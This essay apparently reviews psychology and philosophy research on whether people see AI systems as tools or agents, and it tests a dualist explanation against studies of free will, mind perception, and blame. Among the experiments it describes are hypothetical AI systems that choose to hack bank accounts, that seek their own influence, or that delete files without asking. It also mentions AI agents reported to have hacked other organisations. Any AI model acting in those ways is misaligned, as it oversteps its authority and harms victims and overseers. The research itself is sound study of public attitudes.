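Participants rated how much blame the character deserved for each act. Then they answered questions about its capacities, including whether it could choose and form intentions, and whether it had a soul.

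Most participants said that both humans had souls, but they attributed free will only to the ordinary one. They also attributed free will to the cyborg, which most of them thought had no soul. Likewise, they blamed the ordinary human and the cyborg most, and the uncontrolled human and the robot least.

The second experiment, with 124 new participants, used four characters to cover every combination of soul and choice. The ordinary human had both, the robot had neither, the uncontrolled human had only a soul, and the cyborg had only the capacity for choice. This time the researchers also asked participants about their own beliefs. Although 68% said they believed in souls, whether a character had one hardly affected participants' judgements. Monroe reports in *In-Mind* that the capacity for choice accounted for 41% of the variation in judgements of free will and 52% of the variation in blame.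 Having a soul, or being an "uncaused cause", accounted for 7% of the variation in free will and none in blame.

This is strong evidence against a dualist explanation based on souls. Most participants believed in souls and could have used that belief to sort the characters, but when a character had a soul or the ability to choose, but not both, they judged it by its ability to choose. The "uncaused cause" result matters just as much, because participants didn't require a character to be an uncaused cause before holding it responsible, and being one is very nearly what "starting a new causal chain" means on the strong reading.

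The robot, however, had neither a soul nor the ability to choose, so the lack of either could explain its low ratings. The researchers found that the predictive power shared by soul and choice came almost entirely from the robot. The experiments therefore show that a character without choice gets little blame, but they don't show why people think a robot lacks choice. If participants thought that choosing always takes a soul, they would have denied the cyborg free will too, but most didn't. They might think that choosing takes a living brain, which the cyborg had and the robot lacked, or they might have in mind the robots they have seen, such as those that weld car doors. Either view fits the ratings of all four characters.

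To separate these possibilities, the researchers would have needed a robot that had no living parts and plainly made choices. Malle thinks people could come to see free will in such a machine if they believed it was capable of independent, intentional choice. The participants' answers in the first experiment give this some support. Brown University lists freedom from the control of others among the best predictors of the free will and blame they attributed. A machine that somebody else operates fails this condition whatever it is made of. The children who saw the buttons that seemed to control Sparky may have applied the same condition.

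*Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint* (Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele, 2019) gives the dualist explanation some support. Its five experiments, with 1,596 people, also found that people understand free will as unconstrained conscious choice. But participants attributed less free will to agents who lacked a soul, and to agents whose free will faced scientific threats such as unconscious influences on behaviour. In both cases, participants saw less free will only to the extent that they saw less ability to make conscious decisions.

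So some people may reason that something without a soul cannot choose consciously, and therefore has no free will. If they reason this way about robots, a belief about souls would underlie the judgements of choice that Monroe and colleagues measured. But the inference is easy to block, since participants believed that the cyborg, which had a human brain, could choose despite its missing soul. People may rely on the soul mainly when they have no better evidence. Their beliefs about souls would then be a poor guide to how they will judge a machine they have watched at work.

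### Copies of people

In *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, Sytsma and Snater asked 886 people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and made a copy. For 482 of them, the copy was an android with a perfect computer simulation of their brain inside an artificial body that looked like theirs. The other 404 imagined a molecule-by-molecule duplicate of their body and brain, and were told that the scientists couldn't copy a non-physical soul or mind, if there was one. Participants then rated 25 statements about the copy from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly).

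| Statement about the copy | Android | Physical duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| It would have free will | 4.35 | 4.62 |
| It would make choices | 4.93 | 5.02 |
| It would be responsible for its actions | 4.88 | 4.95 |
| It would be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 |
| It would feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| It would deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |

On average, people slightly agreed that a copy without the original's soul would have free will, and they also agreed that a computer simulation in an artificial body would have it. Their ratings of the two copies differed reliably on only three of the 25 statements, which were about being alive, feeling pain and deserving human rights. The gap in ratings of free will was smaller and could easily be due to chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

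This is a problem for the life-machine division as well as for dualism. Participants distinguished flesh from machinery when asked about life and feeling, but hardly at all when asked about choosing. They also did not seem to think that whatever a computer can do is merely executed without choice, since the android's brain was described as a computer program.

I would be wrong, however, to treat these averages as a consensus.

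Individual answers varied widely, and participants tended to agree with nearly every statement, perhaps because they were willing to go along with the story. The story also presented a favourable case, a perfect copy of the participant's own brain.

People are far less willing to attribute consciousness to AI systems that don't start out as copies of anyone. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 people imagined future systems that looked and behaved just like humans. On average, participants thought such systems would be about as conscious as an ant. Ratings rose when the researchers described the system as an exact digital copy of a human brain, and rose most when a human gradually turned into the AI and kept their memories. A dualist could say that the person's soul remained through the gradual change. A simpler reading is that people find it hard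 to deny consciousness to someone who was already conscious. Either way, these ratings concern consciousness, and a person can think that a machine feels nothing and still expect it to pursue goals.

### Religion and reactions to AI

Religious belief is a good predictor of dualist answers in surveys, which allows an indirect test. If dualism makes people deny agency to machines, religious people should deny it more than nonreligious people do.

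Sytsma and Snater's data give this prediction some support. Participants with a religious affiliation rated the android's free will at 4.24 on average, compared with 4.92 among those with none. For the physical duplicate, the averages were 4.62 and 4.92, a difference that could be due to chance. A believer in souls has reason to doubt both copies, since neither comes with the original's soul, yet the religious participants were more doubtful about the android. They seem to have been distinguishing life from machines more than applying a belief about souls. The evidence is thin, though, because only 125 participants had no affiliation, and when the researchers compared theists with atheists and agnostics, the difference was not reliable for either copy.

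Most other studies of religion and AI measure fear or unease. *God or the Machine?* (2026) found in two samples that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI. A representative sample of 1,021 Chileans answered questions about anxiety, and 411 religious Americans answered questions about threat. The paper suggests that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may explain the result. This is some evidence against the idea that dualists are complacent about AI because they see it as passive, but it doesn't refute it, because people can also fear how others might use a tool.

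Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) came closer to the question of agency in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*. They described a robot called Ellix either as a simple tool that follows human instructions or as a machine that can think, feel and act independently. Participants found the independent Ellix eerier (3.38 versus 1.91 on a seven-point scale among 391 German speakers, and 3.78 versus 2.40 among 617 Americans). The gap was no wider among more religious participants in either experiment, though it should have been if religious people find the very idea of a machine with a mind offensive. German speakers who were more religious found both versions of Ellix somewhat eerier, while religion made no reliable difference among the Americans. General dislike of robots predicted eeriness much better than religion did. But because the researchers stipulated Ellix's abilities,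 the experiments can't show whether religious people would believe in those abilities.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have measured both dualist belief and judgements of AI agency in the same people, although it would be easy to miss one because the literature is spread across psychology, philosophy and robotics. Sytsma and Snater came closest, but they asked about religion rather than about minds and bodies.

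The existing questionnaires would need additions. Forstmann and Burgmer's eight-part scale leaves out vitalism, which is closer than soul belief to what the dualist explanation attributes to people. It also leaves out functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, regardless of what it is made of. Functionalists have the least reason to rule out a machine with goals. For vitalism, researchers could build on Embree and Embree's 1993 questionnaire, which includes ten statements on it.

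Researchers would also have to find out whether people literally believe what they say about machines. Datteri (2025) points out that someone can take the intentional stance towards a robot without believing that its desires exist, and that few studies of human-robot interaction have investigated whether people do believe this. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) have begun to investigate it in a pilot study that distinguishes people who think a robot's mental states are real from those who don't and those who are undecided.

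Even a strong correlation would not show which way the causation runs. Mazor suggests that people hold dualist beliefs partly because expressing them helps a society agree on whose experiences matter morally. He observes that many people dismiss an AI system's apparent sadness as mere matrix multiplication, and compares this with Descartes's view of animals as automata, which Descartes thought absolved people of guilt for eating them. If Mazor is right, some people who say "it's just statistics" first decided that the machine doesn't matter morally and adopted the metaphysics afterwards. His essay is an argument rather than an experiment, and it is more convincing about feelings than about agency.

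An experiment that changed people's dualist beliefs and then asked them about machines could settle the direction of causation, but changing those beliefs may not change how people judge a particular machine. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that attempts to weaken people's belief in free will have little or no effect on their moral judgements, because people judge a particular agent by whether it could choose and don't consult their general belief. If the same holds for machines, AI risk researchers could convince people of materialism, and those people could still call a chatbot a tool because they have never seen it do anything that looks like choosing.

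## Do people treat today's AI systems as tools or as agents?

Researchers test whether people see AI systems as tools in two main ways. They ask people to rate how well a system plans and pursues goals, or they describe a harm that a system contributed to and ask who caused it. The dualist explanation predicts low ratings on both measures, because something that merely runs should not have goals or be the source of its effects. People give AI systems fairly low ratings for agency, but when they read that a system chose to break the law, they often treat it as the main cause of the harm.

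### Less agency than an ant

Most rating studies build on a survey that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. They showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a social robot and God, and asked about mental capacities such as feeling fear. The answers varied along two dimensions, agency (planning and acting) and experience (sensing and feeling). Participants rated the robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child in agency, and about the same as a dead person in experience.

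In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 American participants about 14 real AI systems and 12 other things. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each thing can make plans and work towards goals, and how far it can exercise self-control. The researchers averaged the two ratings to measure perceived agency.

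Participants gave a rock an agency score of 4 and an adult human 94. The AI systems ranged from 22 for Jennie, a robot puppy, to 39 for Cicero, a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy using negotiation and deception. All of them scored above a hard drive and below an ant. The top five, which included Tesla's self-driving car and an early AI agent called AgentGPT, scored about the same as a chicken, the lowest-rated animal. ChatGPT scored in the middle of the AI systems.

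These ratings fit the idea that people see AI as closer to a tool than to an agent, but the scale is coarse. Cicero's score did not differ reliably from a toddler's. People know that toddlers have goals, so participants probably marked them down for lacking self-control. They may have marked down some AI systems for the same reason, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that people think a system has no goals.

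A corporation scored far above every AI system, although it isn't alive. But corporations act through their staff, so someone who thinks only living things can act could still score one highly. Ladak and colleagues think people may be putting AI in a new category, neither fully animate nor fully inanimate, as some psychologists suspect children do with lifelike robots.

Participants judged the systems from a few lines of text, and many didn't know several of the systems. In an earlier study that Ladak and colleagues cite, people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading its responses to three short prompts. The 26 entities also don't include AI agents that now work through long tasks for users, so the ratings may already be out of date.

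### Do people think LLMs have their own goals?

A plan can serve somebody else's goal, so a self-driving car could score well for planning and still be a tool. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asked more directly about AI systems' own goals in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which it has run since 2021 with samples representative of US adults.

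In a supplement to the survey, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 adults to what extent current LLMs have each of 14 capacities, including deciding their own goals, having their own motivations and seeking power. Respondents saw some mind in LLMs overall, but this doesn't show that they believe LLMs have goals, because the overall result also covers capacities such as being rational. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports from the main survey that Americans saw more mind in AI in 2021 than the researchers had predicted, and more still in 2023, but this finding isn't specific to goals either.

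In a statistical analysis of answers to the 14 questions, those about goals, motivations and power-seeking grouped together. Answers about thinking analytically and being rational formed a second group, and answers about feelings and emotions formed a third. So people seem to see having goals as separate from both being clever and being able to feel. Someone can consistently think that an LLM reasons well but has no goals, or that it pursues its own goals without having feelings.

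According to the supplement, people who saw more mind in LLMs tended to see less danger in AI, whereas proponents of the dualist explanation expect people to worry more once they recognise AI agency. This isn't a fair test of their view, because the index of mind perception averaged all 14 capacities, including being friendly with humans and maintaining goals that are safe for humans. People who think LLMs are friendly will naturally worry less. A better test would use only the three questions about goals, motivations and power.

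These answers date from May to July 2023, when, to most people, an LLM was something that answered questions. The newest survey wave with published results is from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a general index of mind perception for that wave but no figures on whether people think LLMs have goals. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave and a supplement in 2025 but gives no results.

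In the 2024 wave, the researchers gave the same survey to a nationally representative sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. The average for mind perception was 45.6 in the representative sample and 40.6 on Prolific. The Prolific users had more experience with AI, and 64% of them had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the representative sample. But neither this experience nor their age, income or politics accounted for the lower ratings. Ladak and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, so the general public might give AI systems somewhat higher ratings than their participants did.

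### Who robbed the bank?

The dualist explanation is about causes, so ratings of mental capacities test it only indirectly. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States directly about causation.

In the study's basic story, a man called Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system considers various options, decides by itself that hacking into bank accounts is the best one, and causes millions of dollars in losses. Fifty people rated, from 0 to 100, how much Henry and the AI had each caused the losses. The average rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for Henry. Participants also blamed the AI more (78 against 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the outcome (68 against 38).

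Possible reasons for this are that the AI was closer to the losses in the chain of events, that it broke the law while Henry did not, and that it seemed to intend the theft. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26% referred to intention or foresight, 20% to autonomy and 18% to breaking a norm.

A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. In one version, Henry tells it to break into accounts at the bank, so he sets both the goal and the means. In the next, which repeats the basic story, he sets only the goal. In the last, Henry mentions that he would like funds for a political campaign, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence and decides to hack the bank.

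| What the AI decided | AI as cause | Henry as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for Henry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Henry's ratings fall after the first version partly because he no longer asks for a crime. A similar change can't explain why the AI's ratings rise, since it hacks the bank in all three versions. Participants saw the AI as more of a cause, and blamed it much more, when hacking was its own idea.

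Participants gave an AI system that chose the means almost the same ratings whether or not it had also chosen the goal. This matters for the debate about AI risk because many scenarios that worry researchers involve a system that chooses a harmful means to a goal somebody gave it. Participants readily saw such a system as the main cause of the harm.

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the losses would have been without Henry, and without the AI. In the version where Henry ordered the hack, participants gave similar answers for both (24 and 22 out of 100). They thought the theft depended about equally on Henry and the AI, but still called Henry more of a cause. They must therefore have been judging something other than who made a difference to the outcome, plausibly control.

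Carro and Lagnado's explanation is roughly that when the middle link in a causal chain works like a mechanism, it passes on whatever the first link started, so people trace the outcome back to the first link. If the middle link has some discretion, its connection to the first is weaker, and people trace the outcome only as far as the middle link. On this account, people treat an AI system as a mechanism when it follows an order and as a source of the outcome when it chooses, even though it is made of the same things in both cases.

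This result is hard to reconcile with the second claim in the dualist explanation, that people think anything computable merely runs. People who believed this should have traced the theft to Henry, or to whoever built the AI, in every version. Participants evidently used something like the modest reading of "starting a new causal chain", which requires only that the system itself chose what to do. Nobody told them that the choice had no earlier causes, and Henry's request had plainly prompted it.

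In the research on free will and blame, an advanced robot got little blame, but it also seemed unable to choose. That research lacked a test of a machine that could choose, and this experiment comes close to one. The machine here had no living parts but plainly did choose, and people blamed it more than they blamed the human.

However, much of the result came from the story's wording. Participants read that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", and they had no reason to doubt it. A sceptic such as Fortnow might accept the story for the sake of the experiment and still deny that any real system could fit it. The experiment also didn't include an ordinary machine for comparison. The AI got 62 out of 100 as a cause even when it only followed orders, but without a rating for a crowbar, we can't tell whether 62 is high for a tool.

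### The same act by a human and a machine

A third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. In one version, the AI told the human to hack the bank. In the other, the AI asked only for money, and the human decided to hack the bank to get it. The table compares the causal ratings for each role with those from the second experiment.

| Role | When a human did it | When the AI did it |
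|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 82 | 56 |
| Hacked the bank on someone's orders | 84 | 62 |
| Asked only for money | 51 | 27 |
| Chose to hack the bank and did so | 93 | 80 |

In every role, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI. This is better evidence for the dualist explanation than anything in the first two experiments, because the human and the machine did the same thing. The result fits an earlier finding by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, whose participants blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for choosing a fertiliser that polluted groundwater.

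Carro and Lagnado prefer an explanation based on autonomy. A human ordered to rob a bank can refuse, and one who goes ahead probably shares the aim, but people may expect an AI system to do as it is told. Other research supports this explanation by showing that people usually see a human who carries out another human's order as more of a cause than the one who gave it, but when the AI carried out Henry's order, people saw Henry as more of a cause than the AI.

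If autonomy explains the gap between human and machine, the gap should shrink when the machine clearly makes its own decision. It shrank from 22 points when the hacker was following orders to 13 when the hacker chose the crime. The remaining gap might reflect a belief that machines can't fully originate anything, doubts about whether an AI understands that theft is wrong, or the fact that a court can imprison only the human. The experiments didn't include an animal, so the results don't establish whether people distinguish living things from machines or humans from everything else.

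A fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants thought the developer was about as much of a cause as Henry when Henry had ordered the hack, and about as much of a cause as the AI when the AI had chosen to carry it out.

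People rated Henry as less responsible when the story included a negligent developer, especially if he had asked only for money, but their ratings of the AI were largely unchanged. If they thought that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to, they should have shifted responsibility from the AI to the programmers once the story mentioned them. They seem to have divided the human responsibility between Henry and the developer without reducing the AI's. They rated each party on a separate scale, so they could raise one rating without lowering another.

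The last experiment divided the AI into an LLM, which interpreted Henry's request and planned the operation, and an "agentic tool", which broke into the accounts under the LLM's step-by-step direction. When Henry had asked only for money, participants gave the agentic tool a causal rating of 78, the LLM 69 and Henry 25. If they had been looking for the part with the most agency, they should have rated the LLM highest, since it did the planning. Causal ratings therefore also depend on how close something is to the harm, and a high rating does not prove that people think they are dealing with an agent.

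The situation also affects how much people blame machines. Edmond Awad and colleagues found that when a human driver and an automated one shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated one less. Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in all the situations they tested. A general belief that machines cannot act would not produce such different results.

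### A tool that shares the credit

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked participants whether an AI was a tool, which Carro and Lagnado did not. They also used a much simpler machine. In their scenario, a driver comes to a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches from the right. An AI assistant can alert the driver by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant was either working or out of order, and the driver either crashed or avoided the crash. The 746 participants each read one version and rated statements about responsibility from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

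After a crash, participants rated a working assistant 47 points more responsible than a broken one, and rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant worked. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating rose 137 points and the driver's fell 43, leaving the two rated about equally responsible. It made no difference whether the assistant had a voice. Yet participants in every version agreed that the assistant was a tool. Longin told Dolan (2023, *Held responsible, yet mere tools*) that people see such assistants as something between tools and human agents.

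People may have meant different things by "responsible". We can say a seat belt was responsible for saving someone's life without thinking it has goals. The large effect when the assistant helped avoid a crash looks like credit of this kind. After a crash, participants still rated the working assistant 68 points less responsible than the driver.

Longin and colleagues tried to rule this out with a second study, in which 194 people read about a crash in a car with a device that did not use AI. Participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was working. The researchers concluded that people share out responsibility because AI is involved. But Dolan describes the device as a set of fog lights. Fog lights make the whole road easier to see, whereas the AI assistant picks out a danger and alerts the driver to it. A fairer comparison would be a simple sensor that beeps when a car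 approaches. If people held the sensor responsible too, the cause would be what the device does rather than the label "AI". The second study also left out the case where the crash was avoided, in which the AI assistant had the largest effect in the first study.

Participants said both that the assistant was a tool and that it shared responsibility. So someone who calls an AI system a tool in a survey may not treat it as one in every other respect.

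### Jurors who blame the software

The question is more pressing in court, because American law doesn't recognise an AI system as a person that can be at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the loss of business data. After some training in the legal meaning of fault, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself.

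About a third of jurors (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their cases. They did so in almost 40% of judgements about the leaked manuscript and the lost data, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and 10% of those about the weight-loss plan. One juror treated the system as a careless employee, putting 65% of the fault for the lost data on it because it had deleted the files "without checking with anyone first". Another treated it more like a defective product, giving it 20% of the fault for the leaked manuscript, but less than the others because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

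The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Three jurors had started with the same figures for the leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. One moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another scaled up the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

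In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user, rather than all of it going to the company. Many of these jurors had only scaled up the other shares in proportion. But in 26 of the 95 cases where the researchers could check, the victim or the user got more than their proportional part.

Jurors who saw the AI as a tool would be expected to move its fault to the company or the user, depending on whose tool they thought it was. This doesn't explain why some jurors blamed the victim more. Perhaps they had regarded the AI as a separate party and divided the fault all over again when it was no longer in the case. Or they may have had no settled view of what the AI was and adjusted the numbers until they looked fair.

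### How far beliefs and blame come apart

Three of these studies measured both beliefs about AI and judgements of responsibility in the same people, and all three found a weak link or none. Longin and colleagues' participants called the assistant a tool whether or not they held it responsible. Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors at the end of the mock trials how well the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves. Jurors who gave higher ratings blamed the AI only slightly more, if at all (a correlation of 0.12, which could easily be due to chance). The correlation is weak partly because the systems people use every day may have little in common with the ones in the cases, and because two questions don't measure perceived agency very reliably.

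Ladak and colleagues' data are better for this purpose because participants rated the same systems on both agency and moral agency. Moral agency here means how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. People who saw more agency in a system tended to give it more moral agency, but perceived agency and experience, which participants also rated, together accounted for only 11% of the variation in moral agency. Among the AI systems, Cicero, a board-game program, ranked first for agency and third from last for moral agency. Tesla's self-driving car ranked first for moral agency, with 55 out of 100, about the same as a chimpanzee. Participants may have been thinking more about the damage a system could do than about its mind, since a car can kill someone and a board-game program can't.

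Blame is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what they believe. It depends partly on perceived choice, as the different versions of Henry's story show, but also on closeness to the harm, how bad the harm could be, and who else could be blamed.

If an unspoken dualist belief makes people treat machines as passive, they should attribute more agency to AI when they state their views than when they judge a case. Longin and colleagues found the reverse, which is a problem for the dualist explanation. Their participants called the assistant a tool and then gave it a share of the responsibility. The hidden belief did not show up in these answers, but it could still show up in faster or less deliberate responses, since dividing up responsibility in a questionnaire is hardly a gut reaction.

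Participants in the blame studies learned that an AI system had already hacked a bank or deleted the files, and only had to decide who was responsible. People who argue about AI risk disagree about whether such things will happen, and the studies don't show whether participants expected them to. Someone could blame the AI in Henry's story without hesitation and still not expect a real system to behave like that. Nguyen and colleagues note, however, that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' computer systems in 2026.

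## Does knowing how a system works make it seem less of an agent?

Proponents of the dualist explanation think experts resist the idea of AI agency because they understand the machinery best. If so, learning how a system works should make it seem less like an agent. Philosophers and psychologists have tested a similar idea with stories about people, and the results fit the prediction fairly well. The evidence about AI is weaker, partly because most researchers have asked about something other than agency.

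### Surprise and the feeling of life

In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (revised 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes summarises his proposed explanation of why understanding a mechanism might make it seem less of an agent. He starts from the idea that the brain constantly learns to predict what will happen next. It soon learns to predict how a rock will behave when you turn it over in your hands. It can't predict the static on a television screen, but the static doesn't matter, so you stop paying attention to it. A live mouse holds your attention and keeps surprising you, however long you watch it.

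Byrnes thinks the brain then treats this surprise as a property of the mouse, much as we think of a joke as funny rather than of ourselves as amused. He calls this apparent property "vitalistic force". Sometimes we can't predict a creature's movements but can predict where they will lead. For example, we can't foresee each movement of a friend's hand at breakfast, but we expect the coffee to end up in her mouth. We then have the further intuition that she *wants* the coffee. People apply the same intuition to their own minds, where ideas and plans appear without warning, and conclude that a self inside them makes the decisions. In this intuitive picture, nothing earlier causes the wanting, which is the strong reading of "starting a new causal chain". Byrnes thinks the intuition corresponds to nothing in the world.

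A complicated clock may surprise someone who can't follow its workings, but they will put this down to not knowing how the gears fit together. Once we think of a thing as a mechanism, it can surprise us without seeming alive. Byrnes thinks that explaining even our own desires as mechanisms can make them seem less like our own. Suppose you learn that you want lunch because your empty stomach has released the hormone ghrelin, which acts on neurons that influence your motivation. You may feel that you don't really want food and that the hormone is controlling you like a puppet.

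Byrnes's account therefore predicts that describing the mechanism will make people, as well as machines, seem less like agents. In practice, machines seem less like agents than people do because everyone knows that a computer has a mechanism, while few people think of their friends that way. But Byrnes thinks people also see vitalistic force in cartoon characters and in machines that "seem alive", so his account supports the fourth claim in the dualist explanation better than the first.

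Some evidence supports the link with surprise. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes an experiment by Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues in which people read about gadgets and attributed more human qualities to those that worked unpredictably than to those that worked predictably. However, a theory by Nicholas Epley and colleagues explains this result just as well. *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* describes their theory that people attribute goals to an unpredictable thing because doing so helps them predict it. On Byrnes's theory, by contrast, the surprise itself makes the thing seem alive.

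Surprise alone is not enough to make something seem like an agent. Infants followed the furry object's "gaze" less when it beeped at random, even though the randomness made it harder to predict. Byrnes could answer that random beeps are like television static, which people soon ignore, but he would then need an independent way to tell which surprises matter.

The same difficulty arises with chatbots, whose answers can surprise developers as well as users. On Byrnes's account, a user may attribute the surprise to something alive in the chatbot, while an engineer attributes it to a mechanism too complicated to follow. To test this, researchers need to keep the chatbot's behaviour the same and change only the explanation.

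### Brain chemistry and free will

The philosopher Eddy Nahmias ran an experiment of this kind on how people judge other people, reported in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility* (2006), a forerunner of his 2007 study with Coates and Kvaran. Students read about Erta, a planet much like ours, where scientists have fully explained the behaviour of the human-like inhabitants. In one version, neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain completely cause every decision, while in the other, psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans do. In both, these causes go back to the Ertans' genes and their environment or upbringing.

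| What causes the Ertans' decisions | They act of their own free will | They deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chemistry | 18% (4 of 22) | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% (18 of 25) | 77% (17 of 22) |

Earlier events settle the Ertans' decisions just as completely in both versions, so the students can't have been objecting only to that. Nahmias thinks they took the neural description to mean that brain chemistry causes what the Ertans do without their thoughts making any difference. This fits Byrnes's example of the hormone, where the explanation of why someone ate lunch seems to leave the person out.

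The groups were small, and Nahmias left out students who failed a check on whether they had understood the story. In the brain chemistry version, about a third failed, and 75% of them said that the Ertans had free will. Including them would raise the 18% figure to just over a third, still about half the figure for the other version. The students who failed often explained that the Ertans are like us and that brain chemistry can't account for everything we do. They resisted a mechanistic explanation of human beings, much as the dualist explanation predicts.

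But Nahmias asked about free will and blame, not goals. A student could deny that the Ertans have free will and still expect them to build houses and raise children. So the experiment doesn't show whether people who learn how a machine works stop expecting it to pursue goals.

Nahmias also considers a rival interpretation, that students who read about thoughts and plans disregarded the claim that earlier events had settled everything. *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics* (Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols, 2017) gives a reason to take this seriously. Nahmias and Thompson report in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* that most people think perfect brain-reading technology could exist, and that about four in five think it wouldn't rule out free will. Rose and colleagues suspected that people say this without really accepting that science could predict all their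 decisions.

The study used an existing story in which neuroscientists predict with 100% accuracy how a woman, Jill, will vote, using brain activity that occurs before she is aware of her decision. In the first experiment, 94% of participants said that she voted freely. Of those, 69% also said that she could have voted for someone else after the brain activity occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her decision. But if she could have done either, the prediction wasn't certain. Participants could see the story throughout, so they hadn't simply forgotten it.

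The effect was weaker when Jill only had to push a button with her left or right hand. Nearly everyone said she chose freely, but only 24% of those people thought she could have used the other hand after the predictive brain activity. Some may have meant only that she had another hand, so in a later experiment the researchers asked whether someone with the same brain activity as Jill could still have decided to use the other hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 5.23, compared with 3.12 when the scientists had altered Jill's brain to make her push the button. This is the best evidence in the paper that people think earlier events don't determine human decisions.

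The last experiment is less convincing. Participants imagined that the universe was recreated as it was just before Jill's decision, and estimated the chance that she would use her other hand this time. Rose and colleagues counted any answer other than 0% or 100% as a sign that participants thought the outcome was open, and 69% gave such an answer. But so did 48% of participants who read that the scientists controlled Jill's choice. Many of them were probably just unsure what would happen.

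People might believe that human choices are open without believing that this makes humans special. In his 2006 paper, Nahmias asked 99 students to imagine the universe recreated over and over from the same starting conditions. He asked whether a particular bolt of lightning would hit the same tree every time, whether one woman would always choose vanilla ice cream, and whether another would always decide to steal a necklace. For the lightning, 49 students answered no, compared with 52 for the ice cream and 55 for the theft. Only nine thought that the lightning would always strike the same tree but that the human choices could turn out differently.

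This is some evidence against the claim that people credit only living things with the power to start new causal chains. But the question asked whether *everything* would happen the same way, so a student thinking of human choices might have answered no even when asked about the lightning. Shaun Nichols found a clearer division with different examples. Most of his participants thought that water had to boil given the same prior conditions, but that a person didn't have to steal a candy bar. Nahmias suspects that people think complicated processes could turn out differently, whether or not they involve a mind. That might explain the different results, since boiling water is simpler than the weather. If he is right, people might come to see a sufficiently complicated computer the same way.

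These experiments didn't include a machine. The participants who judged Jill started out confident that a woman casting a vote is free, and many kept that belief by rejecting part of the story. Few people start out as confident about a computer, so describing its mechanism could do more to make it seem less of an agent. The type of description might matter too. If the story about the AI system that hacked a bank had described its decision as a series of multiplications, people might not have treated the system as the main cause of the theft.

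### Does learning about AI make it seem less like an agent?

People who know little about computers tend to explain a machine's behaviour by its intentions when they have no better explanation, according to research that Martini and colleagues cite. This supports the idea that non-experts are more willing to see agency in AI. Recent studies of AI, however, have mostly measured how willing people are to use it or how easily it persuades them.

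Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test about AI and rated how far they would rely on a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who got ten more answers right rated their reliance about half a point lower on average. Among 401 people in another study, those who knew less about AI had used it more in the previous six months, and differences in general knowledge explained little of this.

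Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. If an AI system predicts how funny people will find a joke, someone who knows little about AI may think it has a sense of humour, while someone who knows more will see that it could do this by matching patterns. In a sample of 1,006 Americans, people with less knowledge did find AI more magical, and this partly accounted for their greater willingness to let it do tasks instead of a human. But for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

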